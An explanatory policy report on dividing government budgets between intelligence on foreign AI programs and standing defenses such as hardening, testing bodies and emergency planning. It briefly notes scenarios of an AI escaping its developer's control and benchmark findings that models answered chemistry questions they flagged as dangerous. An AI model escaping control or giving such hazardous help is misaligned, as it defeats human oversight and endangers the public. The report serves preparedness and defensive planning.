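# How to divide a budget between standing AI defenses and intelligence on foreign AI programs

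## The choice between seeing a threat early and being ready for it

A government that fears a sudden advance in another country's artificial intelligence can pay intelligence agencies to watch foreign AI programs, so that leaders learn of the advance before it does harm. It can also pay for protections that work whether or not anyone saw the advance coming, such as software that is harder to break into or hospitals that keep running when their computers fail. Most governments do some of both, so the budget question is where to spend the next million dollars. This is awkward partly because different people mostly make the decisions about each kind of spending.

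### The feared event

An advance in AI could quickly make a rival more powerful. Its new system might find flaws in another country's software faster than defenders can repair them. It might also help design a weapon, plan a military campaign better than a staff of officers could, or raise the rival's economic output enough to shift the balance of power between the two countries. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers the extreme case, in which the United States or China builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. It lists five ways AGI could shift power: faster growth, influence over the global information environment, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control over the AI itself, and downstream political effects. Only some of these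 are attacks. Loss of control would be dangerous even if the rival meant no harm, and cyber defenses would not prevent a gradual economic decline relative to the rival.

CNAS also argues that owning such a system would not automatically bring dominance. The owner would still have to apply it to particular tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, which could sometimes prove unworkable. This helps planners a little, because it leaves some time between the invention and the harm, though how much depends on the use. A new weapon needs factories, tests and trained crews, while a hacking system needs little more than a network connection, so a breakthrough would probably do harm first through hacking.

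It is also where officials have raised the loudest alarm. In June 2026 the cybersecurity chiefs of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). Their warning was about AI in general, and they cited no classified sources, as CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* pointed out. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that, according to officials, some of the urgency came from foreign progress: Chinese and Japanese models had closed in on American ones faster than intelligence agencies expected. In December, Deccan Chronicle's *China-linked Hackers Likely Breached US Agencies like FBI and CIA,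 Using AI* (2026) relayed a New York Times report of break-ins that officials and specialists largely regard as a sign of worse to come.

None of this is yet the feared event, since hackers can do a great deal of damage with widely known AI. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper on the future of American defense, reported no known AI breakthrough that could undermine US military superiority. That judgment is a year old and may be out of date, because the field changes quickly.

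### Why a new method leaves fewer traces than a new factory

Cold War intelligence analysts counted things such as missile silos and shipyards, which are large, slow to build and hard to hide from a satellite. Even so, analysts could be badly wrong about timing. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, recall that the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, at least five years earlier than US intelligence had estimated.

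Satellites can also watch AI's physical infrastructure, since training a large model takes many specialized chips and a lot of electricity. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, and surveillance of power grids could reveal a site of that size. The same paper cites a 2023 estimate of roughly 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, which is few enough for analysts to work through.

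But the hardware needed for any given capability keeps shrinking. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less computation each year to train a model to the same level. At that rate, with the same type of chip and length of training, a capability that takes a 130-megawatt site today would take about 22 megawatts in a year and less than 4 in two years, when the site would be too small for the list of 500.

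This arithmetic is crude because sixfold is an average across frontier models, and a rival chasing the frontier would probably spend the savings on a stronger model, leaving the building as big as before. That would hardly help the analyst, who would see the same building while the people inside learned to do more with it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes that better algorithms have dominated recent growth in capabilities and that public estimates of the computation behind Anthropic's own models have typically been too high. If outsiders misjudge an American company that publishes a good deal about itself, they will not do better with a secretive foreign one.

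A change of method exists in code, in notes and in the heads of perhaps a few dozen researchers. Finding it takes a human source, an intercepted message or a close reading of technical papers. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Washington with such a change in 2025. Even people with access to a laboratory can remain uncertain. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators from the nonprofit went into Anthropic, with its permission, to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence they found most informative. The evaluators report that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remained significantly uncertain. A spy agency working from fragments should expect to be even less certain. CNAS allows that the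 arrival of AGI might not be a distinct or observable event.

### Forecasts, sea walls and sandbags

A town on a stormy coast faces an everyday version of the same choice, and it gives a convenient set of terms.

A coastal town can pay for satellites, buoys and forecasters to warn it of floods. The equivalent here is *collection*, which means gathering information on foreign AI programs from open sources, human agents, intercepted communications, satellites or tests of released models. If collection goes well, it produces *strategic warning*, which is notice that a rival is nearing or has reached a dangerous capability, early enough to change policy. A flood forecast that arrives as the water comes over the quay is not a warning in this sense, even if it is accurate.

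The town can also build a sea wall, which is a *standing defense*, a protective measure that the government pays for and keeps working whether or not a warning has come. Sandbags and evacuation buses are *surge measures*, which start only after a warning. *Resilience* is the ability to absorb an attack or disruption and recover from it, whoever caused it. For the town, that means wiring set high on the walls, spare pumps, and a second road out. Unlike a wall, resilience starts to matter once the water is in, but the town has to buy most of it in advance, so a budget usually counts it as standing defense.

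Unlike a storm, a rival government can hide from intelligence collection and change its plans to avoid standing defenses.

Intelligence and defenses compete for money, but each depends on the other. Defenses go unused if nobody sees the threat coming, and people who do see it can do little without defenses. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) gives an example in its joint report on Chinese AI models. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and the government later spent billions of dollars removing it. The warning came years before that expense, but it did little for carriers that could not afford anything else.

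### The case for each side

Supporters of collection argue that because no state can defend itself against everything, it should find out what is coming. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs agencies to monitor foreign frontier AI projects that bear on national security. Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) welcomed this, arguing that leaders with more warning can plan their responses better. Collection can also save money by showing that a much-feared program is weak. Although CNAS questions whether anyone could observe the arrival of AGI, it still recommends a technically sophisticated way to track what goes into AGI and how well frontier systems perform.

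Supporters of defenses answer that the warning may never come, or may come and change nothing. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* predicts that other countries will keep any strategically useful breakthrough secret. Chorev and Predd (2025) argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that before the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, policymakers could foresee many of the underlying forces but mostly failed to plan for the worst forms those forces might take. More information would not obviously have helped. Langan Riekhof and Lin also see a motive for reviews of a surprise to dwell on failures of warning, since this lets policymakers escape blame for their own lack of preparation.

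Langan Riekhof and Lin want both foresight and resilience, as nearly everyone does. That is sensible, but it does not tell a planner where to spend the next million. The answer depends largely on how much a given defense relies on knowing the threat. Prompt repair of software flaws helps against most hacking tools, whoever made them, even without intelligence on foreign programs, but nobody can make a vaccine against a particular engineered virus until somebody knows what the virus is.

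### Who decides

Defense and intelligence compete for skilled people as well as money. Jenny Marron of IAPS expected budget and staff cuts to force agencies into trade-offs over the Action Plan, and her colleague Cara Labrador pointed to the federal shortage of AI talent. An expert who can judge how well a Chinese model hacks could also look for vulnerabilities in a hospital's software, but can't do both at once.

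Yet the American budget seldom presents the two together. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes two intelligence budgets. The Director of National Intelligence manages the National Intelligence Program, which serves policymakers across the government, and an under secretary of defense manages a smaller program for tactical military needs. Warning about foreign AI belongs mainly to the national program, since the Director's office lists strategic warning among the purposes of its annual threat assessment (ODNI, 2026).

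The law requires the President to publish only the total budget request for the National Intelligence Program, which is $81.9 billion for fiscal year 2027. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) rules out disclosing anything else that is now classified. Officials justify the details to the House and Senate intelligence committees in classified books. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains that the amounts are listed in a classified schedule that has the legal status of public law. The President and the Appropriations Committees of both chambers receive the schedule, and the committee's rules allow other senators to read the classified annex that contains it. People without access to these documents cannot work out how much the United States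 spends on watching foreign AI, or how it now divides money between that work and standing AI defenses.

Congress funds civilian defenses through separate, public spending bills. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, is part of the Department of Homeland Security and gets its money through that department's bill. The government's main AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is in the Commerce Department, as Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* notes, and Commerce has a different bill and subcommittee. Money for epidemic preparation goes through yet another bill. Anyone can follow these requests program by program. The *Summary of FY27 Requests* from Rep. Davids' office, for example, is detailed enough to include grants for school kitchen equipment.

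Budget labels do not quite match the two functions, so a planner has to sort spending by what it does. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and also defends networks. The Senate's intelligence bill would have the NSA run a three-year pilot to share threat information with frontier AI developers, which is defensive work under an intelligence budget. CAISI's study of Chinese models is a form of collection, but it is paid for from a civilian budget. The Senate bill would also create a strategic warning task force for a Chinese attack on Taiwan, but none of the eleven AI sections in its public text creates one for a foreign AI breakthrough.

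Britain brings the decisions closer together. It funds MI5, the Secret Intelligence Service and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, from a single account, which spent £5.2 billion in 2024-25, according to HM Treasury's *Security and Intelligence Agencies Financial Statement 2024-25* (2025). The Prime Minister answers to Parliament for the agencies collectively, while the Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant, is responsible for their finances. Secrecy is much the same as in Washington. The state auditor checks each agency's accounts and a parliamentary committee examines spending, but the public sees only totals.

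The difference is at the center of government, where some officials deal with both intelligence and defense budgets. The Cabinet Office also runs a cyber and technology fund, worth £118 million in 2024-25, and the deputy national security adviser responsible for it attends meetings on the intelligence agencies' finances. GCHQ itself contains the National Cyber Security Centre, which leads the country's cyber defense. The Treasury settles most budgets in one exercise. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) raised the agencies' budget by £600 million in real terms over the review period. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the same review gave £240 million, through the science and technology department, to the AI Security Institute, which tests AI models. A Treasury official could therefore have weighed one against the other, though that doesn't mean anyone did.

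In the United States, few people could move money between AI defenses and intelligence on foreign AI programs. The President can do it in the annual budget request, since the White House budget office sees both sides. Congress can too, and its Appropriations Committees are best placed to do so because they receive the classified schedule and also write the civilian bills. The Director of National Intelligence cannot do it alone. Midyear reviews may redistribute funds among intelligence programs, but federal law forbids agencies to shift money from one appropriation to another, such as from satellites to hospital cybersecurity grants, unless a statute allows it.

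A planner working for any of these people has a series of questions to answer, and the order matters because the later answers lean on the earlier ones:

1. What would an extra sum reveal if it went to collection, and what would the same sum protect if it went to standing defenses?
2. How long is the *warning interval*, the time between a credible warning and the harm it warns of? Is it longer than the *response time*, which covers both deciding on a defense and putting it in place?
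3. Given the *hit rate*, the share of real threats for which a usable warning arrives in time, which option costs less?
4. What do *false alarms* add to the bill, when a warning triggers a response to a threat that is absent or much smaller than reported?
5. How fast does *readiness decay*, the loss of a defense's effectiveness when nobody renews it, and what does renewal cost?
6. Which defenses will legislators keep paying for through quiet years? How many are *no-regret measures*, worth their cost even if the foreign breakthrough never happens?
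7. Which protections can safely wait for a warning?

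## What money spent on collection buys

An agency can follow a foreign AI program through its chips, power supply, buildings, hiring, papers, released models and unpublished work. All but the unpublished work are at least partly visible from outside, and a small team can follow most of them for a few million dollars a year. A breakthrough would appear first in the unpublished work, and the cost of collecting intelligence on that is secret.

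### Seven signs and their prices

No government publishes a price list for this work. The closest available estimate is in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a joint study by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* prices a different kind of work, an AI-assisted system to warn of wars and coups, and takes its staffing figures from a 2019 congressional estimate for new military space organizations. The system's first phase would cost less than $10 million to set up, then $10 million to $60 million a year for 40 to 300 people, or $200,000 to $250,000 per person. At that rate, a ten-person desk costs $2 million to $2.5 million a year, and each additional million pays for four or five more people. Data licenses are extra, at $5,000 to $500,000 a year.

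The costs below rest on that arithmetic, so they are rough.

| What to watch | What it reveals | What it misses | Rough yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The most computing a program could have | Smuggled or rented chips, and what any chip is doing | One desk, $2–2.5 million, plus trade data |
| Power | How big a site is and how hard it is running | The purpose of the work | Little extra if the data-center desk does it |
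| Data centers | Where the computing is and when more will arrive | Small sites, and the work inside large ones | One desk, plus imagery with no public price |
| Hiring | Which skills a company wants and which teams are growing | Quiet transfers and secret projects | Two or three people, about $0.5 million, plus data licenses |
| Papers | New methods, often in detail | Whatever the company holds back | One desk of people who can read the mathematics and the Chinese |
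| Released models | What the model can do, by direct test | Stronger models still inside the company | From under $1 million for spot checks to tens of millions for a full testing body |
| Internal work | Unreleased models, plans and new methods | Whatever the source cannot see or does not understand | Secret, and probably the highest |

The physical signs work best together. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended in August 2026 that intelligence agencies track foreign computing power with satellite images, infrared sensors, intercepts, human sources and chip accounting, much as they already track material for nuclear weapons. Chip accounting, which adds up what manufacturers ship and where the shipments go, gives a total but locates few of the chips. Infrared sensors help locate data centers, which turn nearly all their electricity into heat. If the known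 sites could hold far fewer chips than the country has bought, the rest are somewhere the analysts have not looked.

None of this shows what the chips are computing. From orbit, a data center training a new model may look like one answering chatbot questions. IFP describes meters that could be used to infer the type of work from the way a site draws power, but someone would have to install them inside the data center, which a secretive rival would be unlikely to allow.

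Released models are the easiest evidence to study. According to *Red Lines*, a CNAS report (Remler, 2026), at least seven Chinese developers now make and release formidable systems with open weights. Anyone who downloads the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run and test the model without spies or satellites. IFP puts the price of one top-end AI server at hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also proposes at least $84 million a year and 184 staff for CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, though much of that would go toward work on American models. A test shows only the minimum a developer can do, because the developer may have a better model it has not released. A rival with a dangerous new hacking model would have good reason not to post it online.

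For internal work, IFP wants the NSA, the CIA and the FBI to collect against Chinese laboratory executives, research leaders, company computer systems, IT contractors, chip firms and regulators. The regulators may be the best value on that list. Remler writes that China's internet regulator keeps a central registry of public-facing AI products, and that developers must submit documents and pass a security assessment before they deploy. One good source at the regulator might see documents from every major company. But a model that a company or the army keeps for its own use need not appear in the registry.

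### What Congress has ordered

The National Intelligence Program's budget request is $81.9 billion, but the share that would go to watching foreign AI is secret. The $84 million that IFP wants for CAISI is about 0.1 percent of the request, and a ten-person desk would be about 0.003 percent. The program could pay for every open-source item in the table, and perhaps it already has.

Both intelligence committees approved bills in 2026, but neither bill's public text specifies how much should go to intelligence on foreign AI. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence says its version would significantly increase funding for the use of frontier models in intelligence and cyber missions. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* found no further detail on that funding in the unclassified text. That funding is for intelligence officers' own use of AI,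 which may also help them monitor foreign AI programs. The House bill would also require the Director of National Intelligence to tell Congress how much each agency spends on open-source intelligence and how many people work on it. This suggests that even the congressional overseers lack a clear figure for spending on the cheapest kind of collection.

The public part of the Senate bill consists of orders, and several would improve contact between the government and people who understand AI. The Senate Intelligence Committee directs counterintelligence officials and the FBI to set up two-way exchanges with AI companies and researchers, and it favors faster security clearances for leading ones. A fellowship would send intelligence employees to work at technology companies. The Director would have to give the President and Congress a risk assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Department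 licenses certain AI exports. The committee also complains that commercial satellite imagery is underfunded, which is one of the few official statements that collection itself is short of money.

The same committee report requires the Director to assess how well the agencies collect intelligence on China's programs in the space between the Earth and the Moon, write a plan for improving that collection, and list the funding needed each year for five years. A planner would want almost exactly this order for Chinese AI, but the bill's AI sections contain no equivalent.

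### DeepSeek and the signs in plain view

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. The company said R1 beat OpenAI's o1, then a leading model of the same kind, on several tests. It also claimed that R1 cost only about $5.5 million to develop, though Balakrishnan and colleagues mention doubts about that figure. Within days DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in more than 120 countries. Senior officials in both the outgoing and incoming administrations said R1 had surprised them.

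The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article written soon afterwards, treats this as a case for more collection. It argues that agencies still aim most of their effort at traditional threats and should move resources toward foreign technology and the economics around it. It proposes turning a small office under the Director into a center that can plan collection. It also lists signs that analysts could have caught. Chinese media had run glowing profiles of DeepSeek since 2023 and described its 1,950-square-meter office. Hangzhou, where the company is based, offered AI developers up to $34.2 million a year in computing vouchers. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written about DeepSeek's capabilities several times, and some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot by the fall of 2024.

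Some of these signs are weaker than they look in hindsight. Many Chinese start-ups had a flattering profile and a new office, and the vouchers were open to other developers. An analyst who flagged every company with those traits would have produced a long list that included DeepSeek. The better signs were technical, such as DeepSeek's release of V3, a strong earlier model, in December, weeks before the alarm over R1.

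Langan Riekhof and Lin read the same episode differently. They write that R1 did not shock most AI researchers, because papers, patents and commercial activity had shown China's progress as it happened. Officials were surprised because they seldom talked to the people who followed that work. Officials and China specialists had also wrongly assumed that China could only advance with better hardware, when American export controls had cut it off from the best chips. Chinese engineers instead wrote software closely fitted to the hardware they could get. Programmers had known this technique for decades but used it less once computing power became cheap.

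The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because The Cipher Brief also calls for easier contact with industry. It reports that an intelligence analyst who wants to call an American technology company must first clear bureaucratic hurdles because the agencies regard the call as foreign intelligence collection, a rule that could be relaxed at almost no cost.

A secret source inside DeepSeek might have revealed R1's results before the release, which published material could not have done. But officials who had paid little attention to V3, which anyone could download, might well have ignored a secret report too. Langan Riekhof and Lin have the better argument in this case, though it holds only for a company that publishes its work, as DeepSeek did.

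### Why the next dollar may belong in analysis

If no one is reading the public evidence about foreign AI programs, collecting more evidence will not help much. The next million dollars would probably do more good if it were spent on four or five people who can read a Chinese technical paper, test a model and explain the result to an official in ten minutes.

There is some evidence that the shortage is in getting findings published. Remler found in June 2026 that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models. Each appeared weeks or months after the model's release, and after the department had finished its own technical analysis. So part of the delay was in publishing finished work, and hiring more testers would not have fixed that. Remler wants an assessment within 72 hours of each release. That seems tight for anything beyond a standard set of tests, but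 even those results would give network defenders some information while the model was still new.

Remler also wants assessments to measure what Chinese models can do in absolute terms, with less emphasis on how far they trail American ones. Absolute measures suit a planner choosing defenses, because whether a hospital's network can withstand a given hacking model doesn't depend on which country is ahead.

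Organization matters as well as headcount. IFP would bring together the people who work on Chinese technology at different agencies, in one place and under one leadership. It would give analysts access to all the raw intercepts and human reporting on those targets, and hire private-sector AI specialists on contract to help interpret them. Most of this costs little compared with a satellite, but such broad access is a security risk because a single traitor could sell all of the material.

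AI may make analysis cheaper. Kruus (2025) and 26 co-authors argue that AI models are on track to automate strategic analysis once done by people, and they imagine a country with "CIA analysts in a data-center." Balakrishnan and colleagues give rough costs for a very ambitious version in the later phases of their study. A suite of models to assist analysts would cost $220 million to $560 million to start, then $240 million to $460 million a year with a staff of 1,200 to 1,300. A single simulation of world conflict would cost $520 million to $1.06 billion to start, then $80 million to $120 million a year with a staff of 400 to 600. These estimates are based on analogies with the space organizations and leave out most of the cost of training the models. The study cites industry forecasts that a frontier model could cost $10 billion by 2026.

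In April 2025, no AI system could consistently predict wars or coups. Models have improved enormously since then, but at least one obstacle remains. These events are rare, so there is little to learn from, and sudden foreign AI breakthroughs are rarer still. AI will probably help sooner with sorting information, which Langan Riekhof and Lin call the fundamental challenge, since papers, patents and company news already give ample early warning to anyone who can pick out what matters. If AI takes over that reading, a planner should expect the priority to change again, because analysis of public material would become cheap and the rival's unpublished information would be what is scarce.

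### Collection as a way to keep options open

Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official who wrote the CNAS report on AGI, argues for collection on different grounds. His report divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, or both have it. The sensible policy differs from phase to phase, so he recommends a tracking system to show leaders which one they are in.

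Two of his other recommendations would require a great deal of collection. One is a scenario exercise in which officials would work out when and how Washington could try to block a Chinese AGI. The other is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first. Stokes has pointed out that American intelligence has not been organized to gather technological secrets for decades, so the money for the second would go first to recruiting and training people. A country that has fallen behind could also attempt sabotage, according to the report quoted in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), and a mistaken assessment in that case could be disastrous.

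On this argument, collection has value that a comparison with defenses can leave out. A firewall protects against an attack, whereas knowledge of a rival's program also supports diplomacy, export controls and imitation. But the argument holds only if the phases can be told apart, and Stokes concedes that they may blur. The report also assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and describes its method as informed speculation.

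Intelligence collection may help budget planners most by revealing foreign intentions. CNAS judges that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and might never. If intelligence agencies could confirm that, the government might need to spend less preparing for a Chinese crash program.

### How satellites closed the missile gap

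The missile gap is the classic case of such a saving. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many Americans believed it was far ahead in long-range missiles. Analysts knew that Soviet factories could build many of them but had few photographs of what the army had deployed. In the national intelligence estimate for 1959, issued in February 1960, they predicted that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the gap.

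In August 1960, after a year and a half of failures, the United States recovered its first film from Corona, a secret program of photographic satellites. That one mission covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier flights of the U-2 spy plane. In June 1961 the official estimate was still 50 to 100 operational Soviet ICBM launchers, though the Air Force estimated more and the Navy far fewer. More film arrived that summer, and in September the estimate dropped to between 10 and 25, closer to the actual number of about four.

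In March 1967, Lyndon Johnson told a small audience in Nashville that space photography alone would have justified ten times what the country had spent on its whole space program, because it had shown that American guesses about Soviet missiles were far off. "We were building things we didn't need to build," he said.

Johnson was boasting, and nobody had audited the saving he claimed. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles even though its leaders knew by late 1961 that it was ahead of the Soviet Union in missiles. Corona may have helped them refuse the Air Force's requests for more, but they did not cut the program to match the threat. Missile contracts still had supporters in Congress and the armed services.

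The photographs were so persuasive partly because the first Soviet missile was so large that its crews needed railways to move it. Analysts could search along the lines, and where they found no missiles, there probably were none. With AI, the lack of a large new data center would not rule out a better method in an existing one, but it would still limit the damage a rival could do. However cleverly the rival trained a hacking model, it would need chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies, and satellites can help estimate how many chips it has.

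The saving would also be limited to defenses that a government buys only because of one foreign program. A government that learned a Chinese project had failed would have reason to cancel a countermeasure designed for it, but would still need to patch hospital software, because criminals attack that too.

### Concealment, deception and closing sources

A rival can hide activities even from instruments built to detect them. The Senate Intelligence Committee says that China and Russia have both conducted nuclear tests since signing the test ban treaty in 1996, and have taken steps to hide them from the international monitoring network. A monitoring station in Kazakhstan did detect one Chinese test in June 2020. AI development can be harder to detect than an underground explosion, because a new training method produces no physical signal like the shaking of the ground, and a company can spread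 the computing over several sites or rent it abroad.

Deception is harder to deal with, because it leads an agency to collect misleading information. Langan Riekhof and Lin call it the easiest way to achieve surprise and give the example of Russia, which made its preparations to invade Ukraine in 2022 look like training exercises. An AI company could release a mediocre model while keeping a better one, or let a source believe in a project that did not exist. IFP recommends that American agencies run operations to track and mislead industrial spies, including AI agents that spy. China's security services can presumably do the same, so an agency has to spend part of any new collection money on checking the intelligence it already has.

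The public signs may not stay public either. IFP notes that OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-3 in detail in 2020 and Google published similar findings in 2022. Leading companies now disclose very little of this. Chinese developers publish more and give away their model weights, partly to win users from American rivals. They could stop when that no longer helps them or when Beijing tells them to. In 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, cut off foreign subscribers from part of its collection.

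Reading public material is the best value now, but an agency that relied on it alone could lose most of its view of foreign AI programs within months if those sources closed, and recruiting a well-placed human source usually takes years. Some money therefore has to go to secret collection well before the public sources close, while secret collection still looks like poor value. This complicates the advice to spend the next dollar on analysis.

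## What money spent on standing defenses buys

A million dollars a year would pay for about three more experts at the US government's AI testing center. Spread across the nation's hospital networks, the same money would make no noticeable difference overall, though it might spare one or two hospitals serious disruption. Both are standing defenses, but they reduce different harms.

Hardening measures, such as secure software and vaccines, make a target more difficult to damage. Permanent expert bodies keep people in government who can tell officials what a new model can do. Rapid-response arrangements, which include plans, legal powers, exercises and people on call, shorten the time officials spend deciding what to do. The response starts only after an alarm, but the government has to pay for the arrangements beforehand.

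| Kind of defense | Harm it reduces | Does it work whatever the source? | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Break-ins, outages, epidemics | Mostly yes, except for items made against one specific threat | Spread over many budgets; one proposed cut at CISA is $707 million |
| Expert bodies | Late or mistaken decisions | Yes for any model they can test, but not for a secret one | About $10–15 million a year in the United States, roughly $80 million in Britain |
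| Rapid response | Damage that spreads while officials work out what to do | Plans and drills do; powers over companies mostly stop at the border | No published total; one duty seat filled day and night costs about $1.8 million a year |

### Hardening

Most hardening helps no matter who the attacker is, and even when there is no attacker. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers around the world. A hospital that could keep working with paper records was better off that day, and would be during a foreign cyberattack too. Moving to post-quantum encryption similarly protects messages from anyone who learns to break older encryption.

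In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the American research institute RAND, Jackson (2026) cites the CrowdStrike failure as an example of how one firm's mistake spreads through its customers. Jackson expects AI accidents to become routine and lists ways to contain them. Infrastructure operators would pay to maintain a manual way of running their systems alongside the automated one. Data centers would be able to stop one misbehaving AI without cutting off their other customers. Firms would limit how fast software agents can act, for example by capping how many orders an agent can place in an hour.

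Some of these measures are much more useful against a rival than others. A cap on a firm's own purchasing agent would do little to stop a foreign hacking system, while manual controls help against either system. A planner who worries about a foreign breakthrough should pay for the manual controls first and leave the cap to the firm, which has its own reasons to want one.

Medical countermeasures also vary in how many threats they cover. Masks, air filters and spare capacity to make vaccines help against many epidemics, natural or engineered, while a finished vaccine usually helps against only one disease. Jackson argues that in the worst cases of AI-assisted bioterrorism, a country would have to rely on resilience during the first phase of the pandemic, before other responses became available. He adds that COVID-19 showed how hard that resilience is to build.

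Hardening has no single budget, partly because much of the work falls to private companies and hospitals. On the federal side, the trade news site MeriTalk reports that the administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by $707 million in fiscal year 2027. At the time of the proposal, the agency already had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025. The proposed cut is about 70 times what Congress appropriates each year for the AI testing center. A planner who studies only programs with "AI" in their names will therefore miss most of the relevant spending.

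Private owners may also spend too little. Jackson recalls a worry from the years after the September 11 attacks that a firm might not pay for protection if it expected harm to reach it anyway through a less careful partner. Public money is probably most useful where one company's weak defenses endanger many others, as with a small supplier whose software runs in hundreds of hospitals.

### Permanent expert bodies

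The American testing center, CAISI, had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by October 2026. Its appropriation is $10 million a year. IFP puts its fiscal 2026 funding at about $15 million by including a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year with overhead, well above the $200,000 to $250,000 for a person on a collection desk. At that price, $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people, even if the center bought no computing. Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times as much money, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

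The center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wants to raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026). That is close to the $26 million that IFP estimates for a limited center, which would run basic tests on new American and foreign models and could do little else. IFP wants $84 million, which would pay for a full version. Rep. Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write the center into law, says it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

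Part of the extra cost of the full center over the limited one would pay for people who help intelligence agencies decide what to collect on foreign AI projects. A planner who funds the full center as a defense would therefore also be paying for better intelligence collection.

An expert body reduces the harm that officials do when they act late or on false beliefs about what a model can do, though it does not stop attacks. A recent example of its work is DualChem, a test that Scale AI developed with the center and released in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached about 67 percent. The models usually answered even the questions they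 identified as ones that might be dangerous. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find them.

That result gives officials a reason to press American developers for better safeguards. It also gives them some idea of how much help a novice could get from a foreign model that anyone can download, whose developer may ignore such pressure. It doesn't help them assess a model that a rival keeps secret. Experience with testing does help, because people who have tested 30 models will understand a report about a new one much faster than people who have tested none.

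The testers have to share their findings, and this is currently a weak point. ABC News reports that the center has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader.

### Rapid-response arrangements

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines three hypothetical emergencies: an AI escapes its developer's control, a foreign state steals a powerful American model, and a model that anyone can download helps people make biological weapons. The government would have to detect each threat, report it to senior officials and respond, and Wasil and colleagues found gaps at every step.

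Developers of powerful models had to report safety test results, but a company that noticed a dangerous ability during development, outside a formal test, had no duty to tell anyone. A government employee who received an alarming report might not know whom to call, and the senior official it eventually reached might not understand why an AI that speeds up AI research was a security problem. There was also little sign of a plan for responding, since the government's National Preparedness Report left out AI risks.

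Wasil and colleagues made ten recommendations. They wanted officials to regularly interview employees of leading AI companies, and inspectors to work inside those companies, as they do at nuclear plants. They wanted a hotline staffed by people who could recognize an AI emergency, an office to prepare for one, written plans with triggers, and regular drills. They also wanted better protection for model weights, because a government cannot take back a stolen model.

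Interviews and inspectors cover only domestic companies, so they would reveal little about a foreign program. The power to halt a dangerous project, which Wasil and colleagues would use within the first 48 hours, also applies only to domestic companies. Plans, drills and a clear division of duties help wherever the threat comes from. Protecting model weights also helps against foreign programs, because a rival's sudden advance might come from a stolen American model.

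In 2026, two new AI models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. IFP judges that the federal government was largely unprepared, despite more than a year of warning that AI was approaching this point. The White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks after the release, CISA still had no access to Mythos. A secretive foreign developer would be far harder to deal with than these two American companies, which had announced their models openly. That the government prepared so little after so much warning also counts against relying on warning.

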